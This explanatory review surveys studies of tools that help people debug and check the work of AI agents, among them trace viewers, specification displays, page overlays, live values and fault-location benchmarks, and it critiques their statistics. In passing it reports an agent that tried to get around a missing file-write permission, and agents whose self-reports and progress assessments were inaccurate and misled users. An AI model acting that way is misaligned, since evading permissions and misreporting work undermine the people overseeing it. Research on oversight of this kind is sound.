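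*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws a graph of an agent's thoughts, actions and results, and labels the connections with terms such as "repetition" or "misinterpretation". Five researchers tried it on a run of a program-repair agent, with no comparison condition. They gave it a median rating of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs. Their ratings for whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5, and some wanted short summaries on the nodes instead of codes like "T0".

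### The results side by side

The tasks differ too much to compare scores across tools, so each row compares a display with the alternative in the same study.

| Tool | Participants | Alternative | Task | With the display | With the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper | 11 | Log files and console output | Find two bugs, 12 minutes each | 6 of 10 attempts | 2 of 12 attempts |
| AgentStepper | 12 | Log files and console output | Answer 14 questions about a run | 67% | 64% |
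| VibeTrace | 20 | Terminal output | Answer multiple-choice questions on excerpts | 95%, in 44 seconds each | 76%, in 100 seconds each |
| Joshi's report | 10 developers | Raw trace | Name the root cause | 89% | 42% |
| Joshi's report | 10 others | Raw trace | Name the root cause | 76% | 18% |
| DiLLS | 12 | Chronological log | List failures in 20 minutes | 3.67 failures | 2.25 failures |
| AGDebugger | 6 | Same messages, no restart or overview | Describe errors in 15 minutes | Same quality | Same quality |
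| XAgen | 8 | Raw logs and AgentOps | Improve a faulty workflow | Higher ratings | Lower ratings |
| TraceView | 5 | None | Inspect a repair run | Mostly favorable ratings | Not measured |

### Why the displays helped

The bug in RepairAgent gives the clearest explanation. The agent called a tool to apply a code change it had proposed. The tool returned a success message, but the code stayed the same. Someone reading the log would see that message and move on, and an accurate summary would repeat it. AgentStepper records the state of the code after every tool call, so its users could see that nothing had changed. The list of changes is useful for the same reason as the calendar in the meeting room example.

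Two of the five AgentStepper users missed the bug anyway, and one log reader found it, perhaps because later steps revealed it. The display made the contradiction easy to see, but users still had to look at the right step and realize what an empty list of changes meant.

In the ExecutionAgent bug, the agent couldn't connect to a running container, a closed-off environment for running software. A list of code changes was probably less useful for this bug, but the result was the same: three of five developers succeeded with the tool, compared with one of six without it. Hutter and Pradel also credit the one-sentence summaries, which let people follow a run without reading every long message. No group had only the summaries or only the code changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

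DiLLS seems to have helped by putting related events next to each other. Its users had the clearest advantage in noticing impractical plans and skipped actions. To notice a skipped action, a reader must compare the plan with what the agents did later, and those entries can be far apart in a log. One participant said that comparing them in the log required constant scrolling back and forth. DiLLS lists each action and its status beside the plan, and nine of the twelve participants used these status labels to decide where to look.

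But such labels can be wrong, as one participant discovered. The agents had revised their plan, found the same article as before and again failed to get the figures from it. The display showed this as progress because the agents had assessed it that way. She doubted the summary, checked it against the detailed record, and concluded that the agents weren't taking all their earlier results into account when they judged their progress.

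Error signals also need interpretation. Yan and colleagues describe a user who had asked an agent to compare two interface designs and present the results as a web page. The page never appeared, and VibeTrace marked three actions in red:

1. A web search had hit a usage limit. Later searches worked, so this error was harmless.
2. A command had failed because it was too long.
3. A call to the tool for writing files had been invalid.

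The second and third errors both happened because nobody had given the agent permission to write files. It had tried to get around this by putting all its notes into one command. The red marks showed the user where to look, but it was the agent's summary at the end of the run that explained the cause and suggested a fix. The summary was right, but if it had been wrong, the user would have had to connect the two errors without help.

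Some failures produce no error. In a case study in *InconLens* (2026), an expert compared five runs of a system that was supposed to rebalance an investment portfolio. Several runs got stuck repeating web searches and never found the prices they needed. The software recorded no errors in these searches, so marking errors in red would not have revealed the problem, though displaying a count of repeated searches might have. The expert found the pattern by comparing these runs with others that had stopped searching and written a script to fetch the prices.

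### How far the numbers can be trusted

All the comparisons were between a display and logs or a message viewer, not output-only review. Unlike the evaluator in the Blender case, the log readers had most or all of the record, so the studies measure how much a display improves on reading the record directly. They don't show how much it would help someone who normally sees only the result. That person starts with less information and could gain more, but may also lack the knowledge to use the display.

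Most of the displays also gave access to the full record. AgentStepper users could open complete messages, and DiLLS users could read the log entries in the bottom layer. The published results don't show whether people who found a fault did so from the summary alone or used it to find the right log entry.

The samples are small, which matters most for AgentStepper. An exact test on the published counts gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the display had no effect. For each bug separately, it is about 0.20, even counting only gaps in AgentStepper's favor. With both bugs pooled, it is about 0.07, counting gaps in either direction. The pooled test treats two attempts by the same person as independent, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

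Hutter and Pradel report a significant difference at the 0.05 level on a Mann-Whitney test for both bug tasks. The usual approximation for that test gives a p-value of about 0.04 on the pooled counts, so they may have combined the tasks. The counts for a single bug are too small to support the claim. AgentStepper may well be as helpful as the percentages suggest, but one more success among the log readers would have narrowed the gap considerably.

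DiLLS and VibeTrace have stronger statistics because every participant used both displays, which removes much of the variation between people. But participants had 20 minutes of instruction and practice with DiLLS before they started, and the paper doesn't mention any practice with the plain log. The teams that built the tools also ran the experiments and chose the runs, so they may have unintentionally picked the kinds of faults that their displays show well.

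Higher confidence isn't evidence of a better diagnosis, because a clear display can make people feel that they understand a run whether or not they do. On the SWE-agent questions, AgentStepper users judged their own performance significantly better than log readers judged theirs, although the median score with AgentStepper was only three points higher. Confidence also rose with DiLLS, where nobody could check the answers, and with Joshi's report, where it nearly doubled among developers.

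The participants also knew from the start that something had gone wrong, or had a question that directed them to the relevant events. People who oversee agents at work first have to notice that a run needs attention. The runs they oversee may also be much longer. Hutter and Pradel cite averages from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the agent, while the AGDebugger logs would fit in a long magazine article. Summaries could be more valuable for longer runs, but they would also have to leave out more.

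### From a diagnosis to a working fix

Most of these tasks ended when the participant described the fault. The developers who used DiLLS proposed solutions but didn't try them, because there wasn't time to change and rerun the system. Joshi had two experts rate the proposed fixes, and those based on the report scored much higher than those based on the raw trace. But the report itself recommended fixes, and nobody reran the agent to test the proposed ones.

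In the second part of the AGDebugger study, Epperson and colleagues gave eight new participants a failed run and a list of the errors that the first six people had found. The participants had 30 minutes to get the agents to the right answer by editing messages and restarting, and only two succeeded.

In one of the runs, the agents had to find the New York Yankees player with the most walks in 1977 and report how many at-bats he had that season. The web agent reached the right page but misread the table of statistics, and the planning agent's instructions were too vague to help. Sometimes the agents returned a famous player's numbers instead. These problems were all on the list, so the participants didn't have to diagnose the run from scratch. Of their 24 edits, 14 added more specific instructions.

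Both successful participants changed an early message. One told the agents to sort a table before reading from it, and the other told them to use code instead of searching the web. Other reasonable edits failed because of how the agents worked. For example, some participants asked the web agent to visit three sites before responding, but it could handle only one task per instruction. People also struggled to tell whether an edit had made any difference, since a language model can respond differently to the same input.

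The diagnoses may still have been right. Magentic-One consistently failed these two tasks, and its agents may have been too weak to follow good advice. In the Blender case, the right rule about the ground plane was enough to produce a working scene. But the AGDebugger results show that a person can list the errors accurately and still not know what to tell the agent. The two people who succeeded knew, or guessed, which instruction the agents could carry out.

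One VibeTrace user had an easier time when the agent built his meal-suggestion web application in a visual style he didn't like. He went back to the step just before the agent started writing code, which kept the earlier discussion of the features, and told it to agree on the design with him first. The agent asked several questions and built a version closer to what he wanted. He didn't have to read any code, but he could see the fault in the result and already knew what he wanted, so the display only had to show him where to restart.

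With XAgen, some participants let the model do part of the diagnosis. They copied passages from its judgments into the agents' instructions, and one said that its feedback was sometimes more thorough than their own. The model compares each task's output with the task's description and expected result, so it can identify the first agent whose output was bad. It isn't given the log and can't determine why the agent produced that output. Wang and colleagues didn't check how often the judgments were right.

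### Whether people were still debugging

In most of these experiments, participants still had to debug, but the better displays made it less work. AgentStepper users reported an average frustration of 2.4 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for log readers, and DiLLS also reduced perceived workload. DiLLS users still spent up to 20 minutes forming and checking hypotheses about how five agents had worked together. AgentStepper users looked for bugs in the harness and failed in four of their ten attempts.

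Some of what participants did fits the idea of an intermediate layer. With DiLLS, people picked out a suspicious action from the overview and then opened only the entries below it. Most of the eight experts who tried VibeTrace on longer tasks started from the conversation, used the graph to find the relevant part, and read the details there instead of following the whole run. That is much less work than searching a log, but the person still has to know what a suspicious step looks like.

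Setting up the displays also takes work. To connect AgentStepper to three existing agents, Hutter and Pradel changed between 39 and 42 lines of code in each and added five to seven calls to AgentStepper. This is a modest amount of work for an agent's developers, but someone who uses a commercial agent without access to its harness couldn't do it. SWE-agent also needed special handling because it works on a copy of the code inside a container and normally hands over its changes only at the end.

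TraceView takes far more work for each new run, because a person has to label the connections before the graph can show them. To mark a step as a misinterpretation, that person must first read the tool's result and notice that the agent misunderstood it. Sajadi and colleagues mention an earlier project in which researchers labeled about 14,000 such connections in 120 runs, and the first round took months. The finished graph can help others understand the run, but the person who labels it has already done much of the diagnosis.

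The only evidence on people who can't debug comes from ten participants in Joshi's study. They did well when a model gave them the cause in plain language, but poorly when they had to find it in the trace. A display that gives the cause this way could let someone name it without debugging, but only if the model has identified the right cause, because a reader who can't follow the trace is unlikely to notice a mistake.

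## Experiments with people who check an agent's result

The developers in the debugging experiments usually knew that something had gone wrong, but someone who gives an agent an everyday task gets a result with no such warning and has to decide whether to accept it. To study that decision, researchers have given people a mix of right and wrong results and recorded which ones they accepted.

### What people missed with an ordinary display

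*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of twelve people each. The participants worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent carries out tasks in a web browser. Its display shows the planned steps, a description of each action, and a summary of each group of actions. Screenshots appear beside the text, and clicking an action opens the matching one.

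In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again. The researchers then checked what the person and the agent had produced together:

| Task | Wrong results | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant in the cart | 1 of 9 | An extra item was missing from the cart |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section |
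| Calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed the youth price |

The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. The record on the screen listed three items, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser visibly held only two.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent guessed the youth price. Three of those six participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

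Participants found the descriptions long and repetitive. Many focused on the final answer and opened the details only if something looked unlikely. This approach can catch an absurd answer, but a plausible total based on a guessed price gives people no reason to look further. One participant trusted the result even after noticing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

This study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the display was better or worse than seeing the answer alone. The wrong results also include cases where the person noticed a problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it.

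### Three shorter displays

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays of finished runs by hand:

- A flowchart showed the main actions in order.
- A citation display gave a short justification of the answer, with links to screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a check mark beside each one the agent appeared to have met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying museum passes didn't want to bring guests.

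Eight of the twelve participants had taken part in the first study. The participants judged two wrong results and one right one with each display, and they could always open the full Magentic-UI record.

| Display | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

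The specification seems to have worked best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The scoring probably favored the citation display. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted that answer for both wrong results shown with citations, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays.

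Participants who used the specification went back to the full record eight times in all, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some had trouble relating its list of requirements to what the agent had done. But one participant ranked the specification first because it was the only display that showed what the agent had failed to find.

On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI record least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, it came first because of its detail.

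### Why a reasonable process misled people

Six participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process themselves.

An agent can follow a good plan but carry out one step badly. In a flowchart, the step "Read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read every review or missed the one that mattered. As in the theory of diagnosis, runs that a reader needs to tell apart produce the same display.

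A reader learns little from such a display, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of an agent's results are right, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of runs with right results and 90% of runs with wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the result is right from 50% to only 51%. An odd process is more informative, because it raises the chance that the result is wrong from 50% to 67%.

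Participants did catch some errors by looking at the process. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. A flowchart can reveal a missing step like this one, but not a step that the agent carried out badly.

On-screen evidence could also falsely reassure people. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because they saw supporting material for every criterion they had thought of. Others didn't open all the screenshots. An agent's own closing report usually gives readers even less to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that self-reports refer to only about one in eleven logged actions.

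### More confidence, but no more errors found

The third study tested a new interface that combined the specification with the full record. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption opened the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged four results with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the results were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each result and could use the web freely.

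Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the individual values spread:

g = c × (average with the new interface − average with the ordinary one) / standard deviation

The factor c is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. For example, people who correctly rejected a wrong result averaged 270.8 seconds with the ordinary interface and 229.6 seconds with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.65 means the average person with the new interface was faster than about 74% of people with the ordinary one.

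| Measure | Ordinary interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all results | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, errors found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), all results | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence (1 to 7), errors missed | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

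Only the last interval excludes zero, and it barely does. The new interface may well have helped people find errors faster, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The figure for errors found leaves out everyone who looked for an error and missed it.

The published averages are precise enough to calculate the underlying counts. Participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the new one didn't increase the number of errors found. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because participants accepted all 24 right results, compared with 22 of 24 with the ordinary interface.

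The change in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure of a wrong answer probably won't look again or ask a colleague. With the ordinary interface, people who accepted a result were more confident on average if it was right (5.05) than if it was wrong (3.64). With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 for right results and 4.82 for wrong ones, so confidence no longer distinguished them. The averages for wrong results rest on only 11 missed errors with each interface, so the size of the change is uncertain.

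The check marks may partly explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. One participant pointed out that the marks always looked 100% certain.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Omissions are especially hard to spot this way. In one task, the agent had to name the members of Apple's board who hadn't held a top executive position at their companies when they joined. It gave only one of the three correct names, and checking that name would not have revealed that the other two were missing.

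The participants may have worked harder than people normally would. Many repeated the task in the browser, which could have reduced the difference between the interfaces. The researchers asked people to explain their judgments but didn't score the explanations, so rejecting a wrong answer counted as accurate even if the person didn't know where the agent had gone wrong.

### Returning to the pages the agent used

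HANSEL picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer so that people can check the evidence directly. It reopens each page with the agent's searches and filters restored, and highlights the relevant passages and settings in red. It is a kind of debugging overlay for web tasks because it shows the state of the agent's search on the page itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 people from a university. Seven came from computing or engineering, and the others from fields such as business and law. Eight had never used an AI tool's agent mode. Each person checked four answers with HANSEL and four with an ordinary chat display that gave the answer and links to its sources. The agent's step-by-step record was available in both conditions. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had to notice the errors and submit the right answers.

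Participants submitted the right answer in 82% of cases with HANSEL and 75% with the chat display, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (61%) with the chat display. Participants who got the right answer were faster with HANSEL, taking an average of 130 seconds compared with 168 seconds without it.

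Session recordings show that people using the chat display often spent time redoing the agent's work in their own browser. One participant kept returning to the step-by-step record to repeat the agent's sorting and filtering. With HANSEL, people finished half of the successful checks without leaving the tool, compared with 2 of 42 without it.

As with DiLLS, confidence rose with HANSEL, from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale. That is a large increase for such a small and uncertain gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for wrong submissions, so it's unclear whether HANSEL made people more confident in their wrong answers. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions, and accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

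This kind of overlay can help people diagnose errors. In one case, the agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It applied the student filter and sorted by price correctly, but it searched in Highland Park, a different city. A person who knows nothing about the agent's code can find the cause by seeing "Highland Park" in the search box, then change the location on the same page and keep the other settings.

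The absence of pages can also be informative. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from its own knowledge without checking a website. HANSEL would have no pages to show for that answer, so the user would know to check it.

### Supervision during the run

People can also oversee an agent while it works, when they still have a chance to prevent a mistake. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four strategies for doing this in a study with 48 participants and live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved.

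Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies. But those strategies didn't improve people's success at intervening to the same degree once a problematic action became visible. No strategy had the best participant ratings on every measure.

Whether people stepped in depended partly on whether they recognized that a risky moment called for their judgment. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. The user should have made that decision, but on the screen it looked like one more step. A display could mark such decisions as they happen, and a user who saw the mark would know what to correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that interrupting the user for every choice would be too much, so someone still has to decide which choices to mark.

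### The Whyline: asking why something did not happen

Researchers were building displays that explain program behavior long before AI agents existed. In 2004, Ko and Myers's *Designing the Whyline* presented a debugging tool for Alice, a programming environment for 3D scenes. Ko and Myers argued that people debug by asking questions, which ordinary debugging tools don't support. With the Whyline, a programmer could ask why something did or didn't happen while the program was running, and see the relevant events from the run.

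Brian, in *Ko AJ, Myers BA (2004). Designing the Whyline*, a review of that work, lists three kinds of answer. They fit the Blender case well, if the question is "Why didn't the tree appear?":

| Kind of answer | What it could be for the missing tree |
|---|---|
| The question rests on a false assumption | The script did place the tree, but outside the camera's view |
| The event always or never happens | The script has no instruction that would ever place a tree |
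| A chain of events led to the outcome | The check included the ground, the ground blocked every position, and the script timed out |

The first kind of answer would have solved the meeting room problem. The user might ask, "Why didn't the agent book Birch?" The right answer is that it did, but a tool would need access to the booking system to give that answer.

*Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program* (2010), which describes a later version of the Whyline for Java, reports that the Alice version cut debugging time by a factor of 8 in the laboratory. None of the recent displays for agents has come close to that. But the same paper notes that Alice was an extremely simple language, with little need for procedures and a rigid definition of output. In such a language, a tool can trace most events back to their causes.

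Only part of an agent's run can be traced this way. A Whyline for agents could trace the missing tree through the script, because the script is an ordinary program. But if the user asked why the agent had chosen Elm, the trace would end at a response from the language model.

Newer tools use language models to answer such questions. With *ChatDBG* (2024), a programmer can type a question such as "why is x null?" and a model runs commands in the debugger to find out. *Answering Developer Questions with Annotated Agent-Discovered Program Traces* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that finds traces to help answer a developer's question. Programmers can ask these tools questions in their own words, but they then have to judge an explanation that a model wrote and that may be wrong.

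People can also write such explanations. In *Literate Tracing* (2025), experts use annotated traces of real runs to explain a program to newcomers. The annotations link each explanation to something the program did, which code comments and general design documents often don't. Such traces could help a newcomer understand how an agent normally works, but they would help less with a new failure, because an expert would have to diagnose the run before annotating it.

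Clearer wording doesn't guarantee better debugging either. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared Python's original error messages with two versions rewritten by a language model, one short and practical and the other with more guidance. People found the rewritten messages more readable and less demanding, especially the short ones, but their objective results didn't match these ratings.

### Live values beside AI-written code

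Another kind of overlay shows what each line of a program does as it runs. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tested one in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023) with 17 students and professional engineers who knew Python. All used an editor with an AI assistant that suggested code. For eight participants, boxes beside the code showed each variable's value at each line and updated immediately with every edit. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add instructions to print any value they wanted to see.

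In one task, the code had to find the most common pair of neighboring letters in a text, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five AI suggestions for this task were wrong. In the other task, which involved a table of data about dogs, two of the five suggestions were right.

All six failed attempts to check the suggestions were by people without live values. In the letter task, three people accepted code that handled ties incorrectly, and in the dog task, three ran out of time before they finished checking. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either task alone. One person failed in both tasks, so five of the nine people without live values failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had them. If live values made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 3% of the time, according to an exact test. This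 is only suggestive, because the calculation combines two kinds of failure and was done after the results were known.

The letter task shows how the overlay helped. Five of the eight people with live values discovered the problem when they saw two pairs with the same count. The final output was a single pair of letters, which did not show the tie. Without live values, only one person found the problem from intermediate values, and four others found it in other ways.

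A person who accepted the wrong code had relied on a false comment in it that the code resolved ties alphabetically. The comment had the same weakness as an agent's self-report or a check mark based on one, because it described what the code was supposed to do. The live values came from running the code, so a false comment couldn't change them.

That may also explain why live values didn't make people overconfident. In the letter task, the typical participant with live values agreed that their code was correct for the given text, while the typical participant without them strongly agreed. For other texts, the typical answer was "neutral" with live values and "agree" without them. These differences weren't statistically significant, but confidence was lower with live values, whereas it rose with check marks and with HANSEL. People can see from a check mark that a requirement has been met,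 but with a list of values they have to work that out themselves, and sometimes they see a reason for doubt. Raw evidence doesn't always make people cautious, though, since HANSEL shows people the original pages and still raised their confidence.

Live values were less useful for fixing code. They let people test a possible fix quickly, but people with no idea for a fix had to look elsewhere, such as on the web. Some participants with live values knew their code was wrong but ran out of time trying to correct it. The AI suggestions date from 2023, and current models would probably get such short functions right. People checking longer programs today would face many more values than fit beside a few lines of code.

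### What each display asks of a reader who cannot program

Some of these displays are useful only to someone who understands code, while others require familiarity with the task.

| Display | What the reader has to do | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-UI's full record | Compare long descriptions with screenshots | The task and the websites |
| Flowchart | Notice a missing or unsuitable step | How someone would normally do the task |
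| Requirements and assumptions | Judge whether the list is complete and each mark is justified | The task and their own preferences |
| HANSEL | Compare the highlighted settings and passages with the request | The task and the websites |
| Whyline | Choose a question and follow a chain of events | The basic parts of the program |
| ChatDBG | Ask about a variable and judge the explanation | Programming and debugging |
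| Live values | Compare the values at each line with the expected ones | The programming language |

The assumptions may be the most useful part of the specification for someone who can't program. For example, a family can immediately say whether it wants guest passes, which software can't determine without asking. In the third Magentic-UI study, three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions and would have changed them for their own use. The requirements are harder to judge because a reader has to consider whether the agent met each one.

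People need little technical knowledge to use HANSEL because the agent's work took place on websites designed for the public. Many agents instead work with files and scripts, which lack that familiar form. Live values wouldn't help a nonprogrammer check this work, since they appear beside lines of code and make sense only to someone who can read the code.

A good overlay could show part of that hidden state in terms of the task. For example, coloring the ground red in the Blender picture would let the evaluator point out the contradiction, because they know that trees are supposed to stand on the ground. A list of collision checks with coordinates would contain the same information, but the evaluator would have to understand the script to use it.

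There is little direct evidence on how people without technical training would perform with any of these displays. The participants in the Magentic-UI studies worked in technology, and those who tested live values already knew Python. Half of the people who tested HANSEL came from outside computing and engineering, but Zhang and colleagues don't report that half's results separately.

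## Tests with models: can software find the fault from the record?

Someone who can't follow a trace could let software look for the fault. Language models already write many of the summaries and failure flags that people read, so people can easily adopt a model's wrong diagnosis. Software can also send runtime signals straight to the agent, which may then fix its own mistake without a person having to diagnose it.

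In repair experiments, researchers vary the information an agent gets about faulty programs and count how many it fixes. In fault-location tests, they give a model the record of a run and check whether it identifies the steps that people marked as faulty.

### Final results or program state

In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote short Python programs, tested them with tests they had also written, and revised the programs twice. In one condition, a model received the details of each failed test, including the expected and actual output. In another, it received the values of the variables before and after each block of code, but not the pass-or-fail result.

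Showing a model the details of failed tests often lowered its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on one set of exercises fell from 89.0% to 79.3% because many of the tests it had written were wrong. It got every expected output right for only 57% of the problems. When the researchers supplied correct tests, the same kind of detail raised its score to 94.5%.

Variable values come from running the program, so they can't contain a wrong expected output. Giving models these values raised GPT-4o's score on another set of exercises from 76.5% to 79.1%, but lowered Llama-3-70B's from 71.2% to 69.6%. On harder competition problems, GPT-4o improved slightly more when told only that its program had failed than when given the variable values.

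### Debuggers for people and for agents

Larger programs give an agent more to investigate. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a standard Python debugger, which pauses a program at a chosen line and prints the values of its variables. It tested the agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of about 300 real bugs from open-source projects, and allowed each agent up to ten edits per bug.

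| Model | Fixed without debugger | Fixed with debugger from the start | Fixed with debugger after five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.2% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
| o1-preview | 10.7% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| o3-mini | 8.5% | 22.1% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.1% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

The debugger helped three of these models a lot, but it helped GPT-4o only when the model had to try simple edits first. On 133 short programming exercises, the debugger did not clearly help, and GPT-4o's score fell from 76.4% to 69.7%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the agents used the debugger without a clear strategy.

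Part of the gain on SWE-bench may come from the instructions, because Yuan and colleagues told only the agents with the debugger to gather enough information before proposing a fix. In the agents without the debugger, most models used their steps mainly for edits.

A debugger designed for people also suits agents poorly, because it reveals the program's state one line at a time and every command requires another response from the model. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, built an alternative that returns the record of a whole function call. The record lists the inputs, each line that ran, every change to a variable, and the value the function returned. They compared three versions of the same agent on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified:

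| Model | Fixed from final output only | Fixed with line-by-line debugger | Fixed with function records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0% | 55.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.4% | 45.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 31.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 | 29.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

The line-by-line debugger barely helped the Claude models and slightly hurt the other two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried the debugger on 191 bugs and gave up on it in 53% of those attempts. With function records, it fixed 62 bugs it had not fixed from the final output. The totals imply that it also failed on 18 bugs it had fixed before, some of them perhaps by chance.

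One of the bugs was in Astropy, a library for astronomers. A function returned a wrong table of which model outputs depend on which inputs, but gave no error message. The agent that saw only the final output kept changing the code and getting the same wrong table. The agent with the line-by-line debugger made no clear progress in 29 rounds. The cause is visible in a few lines of the function record, where a helper function receives the correct values but fills part of the table with 1s instead of those values.

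These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current agents are much better at programming. They may gain less from runtime state because they can work out more from the code alone. But in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, stronger models used the function records more often, so the gain could instead be larger.

### An error that surfaces later

In a run of an agent, too, the step that looks wrong may not be the one that caused the trouble. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, show an example from a coding task in which the agent had to find its way around a repository:

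1. The agent had the directory listing as one long text, but wrote code that treated it as a list of file names. The code was supposed to print the first 20 entries and pick out Python files with "parser" in their names.
2. Python goes through a text one character at a time, so the code printed the words "Directory structure:" with each letter on its own line. It couldn't find any parser files either, since no single letter contains the word "parser".
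3. The agent then concluded that the listing didn't seem to contain file paths as it had expected.

The agent made the mistake in the first step, but the annotators gave the highest impact rating to the wrong conclusion in the third. They rated the faulty code medium and the strange printout low. These ratings make sense as a measure of harm, because the wrong conclusion could misdirect the rest of the run. But if a display put high-impact errors at the top, the reader would see the third step before the first.

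A reader who saw only that step might tell the agent to fetch the listing again, and the same code would fail again. The useful instruction is to split the text into lines. Even someone who can't program might notice that the letters run down the page, but only if the display shows the printout.

### How people label the faulty step

Researchers score software against labels made by people, so they have to decide what counts as the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* calls a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Let τ be the original run and τ′ the same run with one mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The mistake is decisive if:

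Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run contains several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the fault. The annotators had to judge from the logs what correcting a mistake would have changed. Their guidelines also told them to blame the agent that made the most serious mistake, which may not be the agent that made the earliest one.

In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that looks for faults in coding runs. They labeled the runs themselves, starting from the failing test and asking which step had produced the error, then which earlier decision had led to that step, until they found no earlier mistake. They could compare each run with a correct solution and execute the software to settle unclear cases, while most people who oversee an agent can do neither.

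| Collection | Runs | What the software has to find | Agreement on the labels | Best score in the paper that introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | 184 failures, mostly web research | The decisive step | Annotators unsure of 15% to 30%, then discussed until they agreed | 14.2% |
| TRAIL (2025) | 148 runs, web research and coding | Every error, with its place and type | Reviewers changed about 5% of the steps they checked | 18.3% for web research, 5.0% for coding |
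| CodeTraceBench (2026) | About 3,320 coding runs | All faulty steps | Kappa of 0.73 on a 15% sample | F1 of 48.0% |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, so 0.73 is good but leaves some disagreement. The 0.73 is the only figure in the table from people who labeled the same runs independently. TRAIL's reviewers checked existing labels, which makes agreement more likely. About 71% of TRAIL's steps contain no error, so reviewers could leave most steps unchanged even if they often disagreed about the errors.

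### How often software finds it

The scores can't be compared, because the tasks and measures differ. In Who&When, GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases and the faulty step in 14.2%, each with the best method for that task. In runs of at most ten steps, when GPT-4o wasn't given the right answer to the original question, all three methods found the faulty step less often than random guessing would. In runs of more than 90 steps, their accuracy was close to zero.

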